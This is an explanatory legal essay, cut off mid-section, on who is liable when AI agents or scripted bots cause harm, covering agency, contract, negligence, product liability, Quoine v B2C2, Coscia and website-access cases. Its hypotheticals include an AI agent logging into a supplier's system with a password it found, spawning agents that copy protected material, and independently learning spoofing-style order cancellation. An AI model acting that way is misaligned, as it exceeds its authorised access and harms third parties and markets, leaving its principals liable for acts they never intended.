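# Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm on someone's behalf, compared with a scripted bot

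## The parties, the programs and the grounds of liability

When a computer program acting for a person or company harms someone else, courts have to decide who pays. They may hold liable whoever ran the program or the company that built it, or they may hold nobody liable and leave the victim to bear the loss. The question predates modern AI, since programs have traded shares, collected data from websites and answered customers for decades.

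The question of liability became more pressing in 2025, when AI companies began to sell programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's Operator, released on January 23, 2025, could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says that US law has not settled who is liable for such a program's mistakes, and it expects courts to start from existing legal doctrines.

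### Scripted bots, AI agents and the people around them

A scripted bot follows rules that its author wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same action. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model. Given a goal, it chooses its own steps as it runs and acts on outside systems, for instance by sending an email or placing an order.

That difference matters most for proof. Desai and Riedl explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that older software, such as a web crawler or an automated trading system, has a finite set of possible responses. The set may be too large to test in full, but after an accident an engineer can analyse the program and find the error. A large language model, the kind of AI model inside today's agents, can produce any sentence that a language allows, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent built on one might do.

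Many products combine scripted and AI components. Desai and Riedl point out that many chatbots only match keywords and fill in templates, without a language model. AI agents also rely on ordinary code: they usually reach the outside world through fixed interfaces, and a few lines of code can cap what an agent spends. A purchasing tool might use an AI model to read suppliers' emails and a script to send the orders, so a court would have to find out which part went wrong.

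Rule-makers have mostly avoided distinguishing between systems by their technology. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), published a model law on automated contracting that covers both "deterministic" and "non-deterministic" systems. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, issued a non-binding statement in July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce defined AI as autonomous technology. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the features that the taskforce thought legally troublesome: an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user.

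Four roles recur in the cases. The operator starts the program and gives it its task and access; EU law calls a professional operator the deployer. The principal is the person or company the program acts for, very often the operator itself. The provider builds the AI model or agent product and supplies it to operators. A third party is anyone harmed who is neither operator nor provider.

The provider's role often splits further, since one company may train the model and another may build the purchasing tool on top of it. When several companies contribute to a harm, each can blame the others, a difficulty Kolt calls by its older name, the "many hands problem." The companies' contracts with one another usually settle who reimburses whom, but they do not bind an injured person who never signed them.

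### Why a program is not an agent in law

In the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, agency is a relationship between two persons, although in ordinary speech an AI agent also acts as somebody's agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, is the standard American account. It defines agency as a relationship in which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

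A program cannot give that consent. It has no legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. Idaho and Utah have ruled out personhood for AI by statute (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). Agency doctrine also relies on mental states. Whether an agent had actual authority depends on what the agent "reasonably believes" the principal wants (Open Casebook, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*), and courts have no settled way of determining what a program reasonably believed.

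A comment in the Restatement says, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting, compared a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", pursuing private business when the accident happened. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* finds no equivalent for a program, which favours victims. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty tool.

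This may not settle the matter for AI agents. Kolt observes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology changes, and that the drafters cited only one article in support and passed over earlier scholarship on the other side. One possible compromise is to treat agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying agency law when a program is more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that this would fail just where it is needed, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. The principal could therefore avoid liability more easily the more unexpectedly the program acted.

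Vicarious liability runs into the same obstacle. It makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed, even if the payer was not at fault. The usual example is an employer who pays for a tort, or civil wrong, that an employee commits at work. It requires a wrongdoer other than the payer, and a program cannot be one. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK taskforce concluded that under English law a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person that is itself liable.

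The taskforce left two other routes to liability. First, an employer may still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Second, some duties are "non-delegable", such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work or a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. Whoever owes such a duty will probably be liable if an AI system causes the harm, even if the decision to use AI was careful. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that American courts could plausibly go further and extend employers' liability to AI agents that act for designers or users, though this is a proposal about where the law could move.

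### An order for 1,000 units

An invented case helps to compare the grounds for suing. A firm uses a program to order ten drums of cleaning solvent from the same supplier every month. One month the program orders 1,000. The supplier delivers them overnight to a yard the firm shares with a neighbouring business, where some drums leak and ruin the neighbour's stock. The supplier wants payment for all 1,000 drums, and the neighbour wants compensation. The firm is both operator and principal, while the supplier and the neighbour are third parties.

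Suppose the program was a script, and an employee updating it typed 1000 instead of 10. Now suppose it was an AI agent, and nobody typed a wrong figure. The firm had told the agent to keep solvent in stock at a good price. The supplier emailed to announce a discount on orders of 1,000 or more, and the agent misread that threshold as a minimum order.

### Contract

To recover the price, the supplier must show that the two firms made a contract, that the supplier performed its side, and that the buyer has not paid. The disputed step is attribution, which means legally treating what the program did as the act of the firm. Attribution does not depend on whether anyone was careless.

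Under Article 7 of UNCITRAL's model law, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This holds even if the outcome is surprising. The model law is a template for countries to enact, but American law already takes a similar approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which defines "electronic agent" broadly enough to include any program that acts without an individual's review. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which enacts the rule in that state, allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. Under these rules, the firm ordered the 1,000 drums in both versions.

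Some doubt remains about the AI agent where no such rule applies. With a deterministic program, courts can infer the intention to contract from the decision to run it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce can the law of contract adapt* quotes the scholar Lauren Scholz's view that vague instructions may not be enough to support a contractual promise. "Keep solvent in stock at a good price" is fairly vague. A supplier could answer that the firm connected the agent to its ordering account, and that outsiders needed to know nothing more.

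The firm's better defence is mistake, which the model law covers in Article 8, an optional provision for states. The article bars the supplier from relying on the order only if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it. An order for a hundred times the usual quantity ought to make a supplier suspect a mistake, whether a scripted bot or an AI agent sent it. The AI agent's order may make the mistake more obvious, for example by mentioning "your minimum of 1,000" to a supplier that has no minimum. But as misreadings by AI agents become common knowledge, the firm could find it harder to show that it could not reasonably have expected the order.

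American law gives individuals a separate right to avoid an automated transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. A consumer whose shopping agent bought too much might be able to use this right, but the purchasing firm probably could not, because it is not an individual.

### Negligence

The neighbour has no contract with anyone involved and will probably sue in negligence. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and that the breach caused harm of a foreseeable kind. A negligence claim will seldom help the supplier, because courts in England and the United States rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

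In the script case, the neighbour can easily point to a mistake, because an employee typed the wrong number at work and nobody checked it. If that was careless, the firm is vicariously liable for the employee, even if its managers did everything right. The evidence is also easy to preserve. The faulty line is in the file, a version history may show who changed it, and the script will order 1,000 again each time someone runs it on the same input.

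If a purchasing clerk had misread the email, the firm would have been liable for the clerk's mistake. Because an AI agent misread it, the neighbour must show that a person was careless earlier, such as in choosing this agent, letting it buy without a limit, or leaving its orders unreviewed. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, legal scholars whom Kolt cites, argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. Without vicarious liability for programs, the purchasing firm may come close to getting that lighter duty.

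A common way to judge the earlier decision is the Learned Hand test. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a cap on order size costs the firm $200 a year in staff time, the chance of a wildly oversized order is 1 per cent a year, and such an order would do $60,000 of damage. The expected loss is $600 a year, which is more than the cap costs, so leaving it out was negligent. The result is the same for the script and the AI agent if P is the same, and the cap would have stopped either order. The switch to AI therefore does little to weaken the claim of a neighbour who can point to a missing cap.

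Other accusations are harder to prove. If the neighbour claims that the firm or the provider tested the agent too little, it must also show that better testing would have prevented this misreading. A carefully built agent might have made the same error, and might order ten if run again on the same email. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) identifies this as the central difficulty, because even a good system makes some errors and the victim knows far less about the system than the provider does. Missing records make proof even harder, but Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, an account of the UK taskforce's draft, notes that courts can take a practical approach where a system failed to log key inputs, as they have in other technically complex cases.

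The agent's choice does not necessarily break the chain of causation between the firm's carelessness and the damage. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) relays an analogy with a child, whose deliberate act does not usually lead courts to excuse a careless adult. Where several companies were careless but no single lapse was enough to cause the harm, English law may also accept that each company "materially contributed" to it.

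The neighbour could also sue the provider. According to SCL, the taskforce considers that developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, while companies that train general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when someone uses a model in a way that was unforeseeable or inadequately tested. The maker of a specialised purchasing agent is therefore a more promising defendant than the company whose model it runs on.

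### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the defendant's conduct. The claimant must show that the defendant made or sold a product, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect injured a person or damaged other property. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and liability for it is strict, so the maker's care is no defence. A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The third kind is a lack of adequate warnings.

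If the firm wrote its own script, the neighbour has no separate producer to sue. If a software company supplied the script and mistyped the quantity in this customer's copy alone, the error resembles a manufacturing defect, and the neighbour would not have to prove carelessness. The AI agent's misreading does not fit that category well, because every copy works as its provider designed it. Herbosch expects courts to treat most such errors as design defects and to weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which brings back much of the inquiry into reasonable care. The neighbour would need to identify a better design, such as one that requires a person to confirm any order far above the usual amount.

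Either claim could fail at the outset if software is not a product. Product liability developed for physical goods, and American courts have not settled how far it covers AI agents. In England, SCL reports that the strict regime of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally applies to AI only inside a tangible product. A purchasing program that runs on an office computer would probably fall outside the Act. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the rules.

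### Statutes that require intent

Some statutes apply only to people who acted intentionally or knowingly, so a claimant must prove that state of mind as well as the forbidden act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking statute, is the most important of these for AI agents. Many of its provisions require intentional or knowing access to a computer without authorisation. Neither version of the purchasing order meets such a test, since the firm wanted ten drums and deceived nobody.

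The difference between the two programs would matter if the program had also logged into the supplier's internal system, with a password it found in an email, to confirm that the drums were available. A script would do this only if someone had written the instruction, and that line of code is good evidence of what its author meant to do. An AI agent might do it on its own. The firm's instruction to keep solvent in stock shows no intention to enter another company's system, and the agent has no intention that a court can assign to anyone.

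Mukherjee and Chang see a general gap here. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The programs cannot be defendants, the user's request was innocent, and the provider can say it sells a general-purpose tool. They propose that courts examine how a system works for evidence about the people behind it, using its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A claimant taking a more ordinary approach would look for evidence that the firm had been warned. If the firm learned of such a login and let the agent carry on, a later login would look much more like the firm's own knowing act.

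### Agency law as a guide, or ordinary tort law

Scholars disagree about how much these doctrines need to change. Kolt uses agency law to identify the problems that delegation creates, without asking courts to declare AI agents legal agents. An agent may know things its principal does not, exceed its authority, serve other interests, or pass work to other agents. Principals address these problems in human agents through pay, supervision and penalties. Those tools work badly on software that acts too fast for anyone to watch and loses nothing when penalized, so Kolt places liability on the people and companies around it.

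The burden would fall on those best able to prevent the harm and to pay for it. Kolt prefers this to a test of blame, under which everyone involved could point to the agent's autonomy. California has since barred that argument by statute. Kolt takes two rules from the Restatement for when a principal is liable. The first covers torts that the agent commits within its actual authority or that the principal later ratifies. The second covers harm caused by the principal's own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or controlling the agent. In the solvent case, the firm could deny that it authorised an order for 1,000 drums, but it could still be liable under the second rule if it was negligent in letting the agent place the order.

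Kolt sees problems with applying the Restatement to AI agents. The Restatement limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may suit AI agents poorly because their behaviour is hard to predict. It also expects more care from agents with special skills. If courts held specialised AI agents to that higher standard, large, well-funded companies might stop building them and leave the field to firms with fewer resources for safety.

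Maarten Herbosch makes the case for existing law, at length in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) and more briefly in the later essay. Herbosch argues that AI agents resemble traditional products more than most scholars assume. Providers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of harm through their prices, so they should normally bear the loss. Users should answer for risks they knowingly took. For example, a doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate cannot leave all the blame with its maker. Herbosch also warns that too much liability could hold back tools that also benefit people who never pay for them.

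Even so, Herbosch would adjust the present rules. Courts could treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make the provider strictly liable. They could also borrow the "loss of chance" rule from medical cases. Under that rule, the victim receives damages equal to the total harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant's fault caused it. If better testing had a 30 per cent chance of preventing the solvent order, a neighbour with $60,000 of ruined stock would receive $18,000.

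The two positions are closer on the operator's liability than they look, because a rule about careless selection and supervision of an agent amounts to negligence law. They differ mainly over harm that no careful operator could have foreseen. Kolt questions whether foreseeability should limit liability when the agent is this unpredictable. Herbosch's adjustments would help the neighbour against the provider, but the neighbour would probably recover nothing from a firm that had set a sensible cap, checked its orders and still suffered a freak error.

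## Trading programs: whose state of mind counts

Programs have traded on financial markets for decades, often making contracts while nobody watches. Two cases show how courts assess the state of mind behind an automated trade. In Singapore, judges had to decide whether a seller had knowingly exploited a buyer's mistake. In Chicago, a jury had to decide whether a trader meant to cancel his orders when his software placed them. Both cases involved scripted bots, and the evidence came largely from how a person had designed the program.

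### Quoine v. B2C2: a forgotten password change

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, meaning it constantly offered both to buy and to sell so that other traders always had someone to deal with. Its Quoter Program set its prices using data from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, was also a market-maker on the exchange and used its own software.

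In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal traced the trouble to 13 April 2017, when Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but did not make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost its outside price data and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an alert because alerts were turned off. Quoine did about 98 per cent of the market-making on the exchange, so almost nothing replaced the remaining orders as traders used them up.

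By the night of 19 April, very few orders remained. The exchange also lent cryptocurrency to traders, and it checked their solvency by simulating the cost of closing their positions at the prices then on offer. With so few orders, the simulation showed that two traders who had borrowed ether, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, might be unable to repay. The exchange's software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

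That price came from B2C2. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed nearly all of its trading software, which normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few orders, and the program could not run without a starting number. He therefore gave it a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a going rate of about 0.04.

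Thirteen trades went through at or just below 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate, and received about 3,092 bitcoin. Pulsar had about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange sold about 3,000 bitcoin in its name.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because the exchange's user agreement said that filled orders were irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk notice on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the notice was never part of the agreement, because Quoine had not done enough to draw users' attention to it.

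### The programmer's knowledge

That left Quoine with the defence of mistake. A bad bargain is normally binding, but Singapore law gives a mistaken party two ways to escape it. Under the common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law, a court can set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and also acted unconscionably. Both require a finding about what B2C2 knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning.

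Quoine asked the court to imagine that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange. The trial judge found this artificial because the traders had chosen to trade through computers. The judge contrasted the software with a kitchen blender. The person who switches on a blender is there when it runs, so their intention explains what it does. Trading software acts long after anyone has given it instructions, so the judge looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the relevant part.

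Four of the five appeal judges agreed. Their reasoning depended on B2C2's software being deterministic, which means the same market data would always produce the same order. A court can trace such an order back to the instruction behind it and ask why somebody wrote that instruction. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept the deep price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. He did not need to foresee the particular mistake.

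The majority also considered what both the program's author and the person running it knew at any point from the programming until the contract was made. If Boonen had discovered Quoine's failure on 18 April and left his software running to profit from it, the court would have taken that into account.

The evidence favoured Boonen. He had twice lowered the deep price, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if an order at that price was ever filled, which he thought unlikely. Nothing suggested he had considered forced purchases by traders who had borrowed. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

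This part of the judgment carries less weight than its fame suggests, because the court examined Boonen's knowledge only on the assumption that there had been a relevant mistake. The majority had already held that the buyers made no mistake about a term of the contract. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the software did that. The buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but a mistake about background circumstances does not make a contract void at common law.

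Boonen was also a director of the company that used his software, so the court did not have to choose between the programmer's knowledge and the user's. Many firms, however, buy software from an outside developer, who may understand exactly how a fallback price works but know nothing about the firm's market. The firm knows its market but may never have read the code. If a court considered only the developer's knowledge, the firm could escape the consequences of what it knew. The majority's reference to the person running the program helps to prevent that.

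### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let the cancellation stand. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, so he relied on equity. His test was what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. In his view such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's email showed that B2C2 drew that conclusion as soon as it saw the trades.

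Mance thought the majority's test almost impossible to satisfy. Quoine would have to prove either that Boonen foresaw that particular night's events or that every conceivable trade at the deep price would result from a mistake. The test also left out market conditions at the time of the trade, which people usually rely on to recognise a pricing error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he did not accept that people who trade by computer submit unconditionally to whatever the computer does.

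Quoine's carelessness did not change his mind. He pointed out that the same failure could have happened without anyone's fault, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Under his approach, though, a court could still refuse to undo the original trade if B2C2's software had resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer before anyone noticed the error.

The majority answered that the traders had agreed to deal through algorithms without reserving any right to review the results. It saw no principled basis for judges to check afterwards whether the contract was reasonable. The majority's approach gives traders certainty, but it gave B2C2 a very large windfall. Mance's rule would prevent the windfall but leave traders unsure whether an extreme trade would stand. An exchange can avoid the problem by putting a clear cancellation rule in its user agreement, which Quoine had failed to do.

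Quoine therefore remained liable to B2C2 for breach of contract, with damages to be assessed later. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much that doing so would have caused substantial hardship. The appeal judges also rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

### Coscia: orders designed to be cancelled

The design of a trading program helped to clear the person behind it in *Quoine*, but the design of another helped to convict the person behind it in *United States v. Coscia*, which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, decided in 2017.

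Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 2011 he used two programs that Jeremiah Park, a programmer, had written to Coscia's instructions. The programs placed small orders that Coscia wanted filled and, on the opposite side of the market, large orders that he did not want filled.

Suppose copper futures trade at $100 and a trader wants to buy at $99. The trader's program places a small order to buy at $99 and then several large orders to sell. Other traders see what looks like heavy selling, lower their prices, and sell to the small order at $99. The program cancels the large orders within a fraction of a second. It can then do the reverse, placing large buy orders to push the price up and selling what it just bought.

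An American statute from 2010 prohibits this practice, known as spoofing, and defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The offence requires intent because honest traders also cancel orders constantly as prices move. Prosecutors had to prove what Coscia meant to do when his software placed each order.

Much of the proof came from Park, who told the jury that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" and to pump the market. The code matched that account. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once the small order had been filled. It also cancelled them if another trader accepted any part of them, which makes little sense for someone who wants to trade.

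The trading records supported the same conclusion. On the Chicago exchange, about 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Coscia argued that the large orders were genuine, because anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and that the statute was too vague for traders to know what it prohibited. The court rejected both arguments. Some lawful orders cancel automatically if a condition is not met, but the traders who place them want them filled if it is met. The court upheld Coscia's convictions for spoofing and commodities fraud, for which he had been sentenced to three years in prison.

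Coscia had decided what the program should do and explained its purpose to Park, who wrote it, so the court did not need to ask what the software intended or rely on Park's state of mind. If Coscia had written the code himself and told nobody, prosecutors would have lost their best witness, but the cancellation rules and the records would still have supported their case.

### Rules that bind the user without asking what anyone knew

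Legislation has greatly simplified the basic question of whether a contract exists. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for American states to adopt, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999. Section 14 lets two programs form a contract even if no individual knows about it. It also lets a program and an individual form one, for example when a shopper clicks a button knowing that this will complete a purchase.

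According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so it does not cover mistakes like the one in *Quoine*.

The drafters also considered programs that might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They suggested in a comment that courts could interpret "electronic agent" to account for such abilities. This makes it hard to argue that the act covers only scripted bots, but leaves open how a court should identify an intention that nobody programmed.

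English judges reached a similar position without a statute. In a 2007 case that the Singapore Court of Appeal relied on, insurers had supplied their pricing rules to a software company, whose system issued policies to brokers' customers. The court held that an insurer was bound by a policy even before it knew the policy existed. The insurer had invited brokers to use the software and had agreed to accept the results.

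The model law that UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted in 2024 takes the same approach to attribution. Its official guide says that an action belongs to the person with the strongest link to it. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, and what is customary in the trade. That person need not have known what the system was doing. In *Quoine*, the exchange controlled the software, but the software placed the purchase orders on the borrowers' behalf, and the court treated the borrowers as the buyers.

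The model law's drafters also considered a rule on state of mind. One suggestion was that a person's state of mind could be shown by how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. The drafters omitted the rule because legal systems differ too much in how they treat knowledge and intention, and they left judges to decide which facts matter. Under the model law, using an automated system is not in itself an excuse for breaking a legal rule.

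Article 8, the optional provision on unexpected actions, comes closest to the dispute in *Quoine*. The borrowers could argue that they could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but they would also have to show that B2C2 knew or should have known this. They would probably succeed if the court imagined a reasonable trader watching the market that night, as Mance did, but might fail if it asked what B2C2 could have known while its staff were away and its software was working as designed. The guide refers to what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known, which does not clearly settle which approach a court should take.

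Any agreement between the parties overrides the article, so businesses can write their own rules for reversing erroneous trades. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for automated contracts. The European Law Institute had not approved these terms as of May 2026.

### When nobody wrote the steps

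Suppose a firm connects an AI agent to a cryptocurrency exchange and tells it to make as much profit as it can without risking more than a fixed sum. The exchange then fails as Quoine's did, and the agent finds no competing sellers and offers ether at 10 bitcoin. The rules on contract formation bind the firm to the sale, just as they would if it had used a scripted bot. It is harder to decide whether the buyer can escape the sale.

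The majority's test in *Quoine* gives a court little to examine here, because nobody typed in an instruction to trade at 10 bitcoin. The engineers who trained the underlying model had probably never heard of this exchange. The firm's staff wanted profit, as every trader does. A court could still ask whether anyone learned of the problem during the night and let the agent continue, but if nobody was watching, the firm would appear to have known nothing.

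The trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop further, particularly for a computer with artificial intelligence that could "be said to have a mind of its own". B2C2's software was not like that, so neither court had to decide whose knowledge would count in such a case.

Mance's test works better because it does not depend on how the program reached its price. A reasonable trader who saw ether selling at 250 times the market rate would suspect a breakdown, whether the price came from a line of code or from an AI model. The data an AI agent was processing might even include evidence of the breakdown, such as normal prices on every other exchange. But Mance was deciding only whether to undo a contract, and his test would not justify punishing anyone.

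Suppose the same agent discovers that large orders move the price and that it can cancel them before anyone accepts. It begins trading much as Coscia's programs did. The records might show the same pattern of small orders filled and large orders cancelled, but no one like Park could describe the plan, and no person would have written a cancellation rule. If the firm's managers saw the pattern and let it continue, prosecutors could argue that they had adopted it. If the managers never looked, it would be very difficult to prove that anyone intended to cancel the orders. The intent that the CFAA requires raises a similar problem.

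### Objective standards, and what they leave out

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that present-day AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do, so rules that depend on intention might shield the use of AI from liability. They propose applying objective standards, which judge conduct without relying on what the actor intended.

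Under such standards, a court can presume that an actor intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can disregard intention and either require reasonable care or impose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin regard the people who design, deploy and use AI as the real parties in interest, so the standard would apply to them.

Ayres and Balkin base part of their argument on why courts consider intention. In American defamation law, a public official must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That rule protects people from being frightened into silence. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no freedom of speech to protect, and that a false statement by an AI system is more like the output of a defective product. In their view, a court should ask whether the companies behind the system took reasonable steps to reduce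 the risk.

For the trading agent, this would shift the focus from what the managers were thinking to what they did. A firm that lets an AI agent trade overnight could reasonably be expected to limit how far the agent's prices may stray from those on other exchanges, and to monitor for orders that the agent repeatedly places and cancels. The firm could not improve its legal position by choosing not to monitor the agent.

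The proposal would change little in negligence, where the standard is already objective. It would change contract law more, because Singapore's courts have held that negotiating parties owe each other no duty of care and that carelessness alone is not enough to set a contract aside for mistake.

Spoofing presents a more serious objection. Placing a large order and cancelling it is a crime only if the trader intended to cancel it from the start. Without that element, a court would have no obvious way to distinguish Coscia from a trader who cancelled orders because the market had moved. Presuming that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions would not help much, since every active trader can foresee cancelling many orders. Regulators could write a rule about conduct instead, such as a limit on the share of orders a firm may cancel, but it would also catch some honest trading.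 Imprisoning a manager for failing to monitor software is also harder to justify than imprisoning one who asked for decoy orders.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep intention as a legal category. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat AI-generated conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine. They draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies as they worked. An agent that repeatedly placed large orders, cancelled them and profited from the price change might then count as acting intentionally, even though nobody had told it to trade that way.

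This would not require making the agent a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of the paper, Gervais and Nay separate a system's legal status from the question of who is responsible for its conduct, which could be developers, deployers or users. Their approach preserves the distinction that spoofing law depends on, but a firm could face liability for an intentional wrong that none of its staff intended. That may be acceptable when the remedy is to return the profits, but it is much less acceptable when the penalty is prison.

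Both proposals also need an identifiable person or company to hold responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan argues that there may not be one, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, temples and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in that position. Quoine and B2C2 were companies with known owners and accounts on the same exchange. If the counterparty had been an agent started anonymously, a finding about its intentions would have done little to help anyone recover the money.

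## Shopping agents and website bots: Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Quoine* and *Coscia*, it was clear whose software had placed the orders. When a shopping agent enters a retailer's website, the visitor could be either the company that supplies the agent or the customer who tells it what to buy, and a retailer that wants to keep the agent out has to work out which. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that the visitor was probably the customer. In earlier cases about scripted bots, courts had treated the company behind the program as the visitor, usually without discussing the point.

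### Crawlers and borrowed accounts

Bidder's Edge ran a website where shoppers could search many online auctions at once. It collected the listings with a crawler, a program that automatically requests one web page after another. The crawler visited eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay blocked 169 of the crawler's internet addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers, which hide where a request comes from.

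In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay's site. The judge relied on trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with another person's movable property, here eBay's servers. The crawler made up at most about 1.5 per cent of the requests eBay received, so it did little harm by itself. But the judge expected other companies to copy Bidder's Edge if the court allowed the crawling, and their combined crawlers might slow or crash eBay's site. The crawler's visits plainly counted as visits by Bidder's Edge, which ran the program for its own business and chose where to send it.

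*Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016, involved a company that used a website on behalf of the site's users. Power let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting friends, and its software sent the invitations through Facebook with the users' permission. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

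The court held Power liable under the CFAA for what it did after the letter. Power could reasonably have thought at first that its users' consent was enough. But Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their accounts with it. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown that person out, they can't rely on the friend's permission to go back in.

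Later rulings narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not violated it by searching a licence-plate database in return for money, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a person with permission to use a computer "exceeds authorized access" by taking information from off-limits areas, such as restricted files, but not by misusing information they are allowed to see.

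The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning in 2022 to hiQ, a company that used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* quotes the court's view that the public parts of a website "lack limitations on access", so there was no authorisation for LinkedIn to withhold. The trial court still found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles, and hiQ eventually accepted a $500,000 judgment against it and a permanent ban.

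### How Comet's assistant buys something

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer, but it also includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) describes how the Assistant works.

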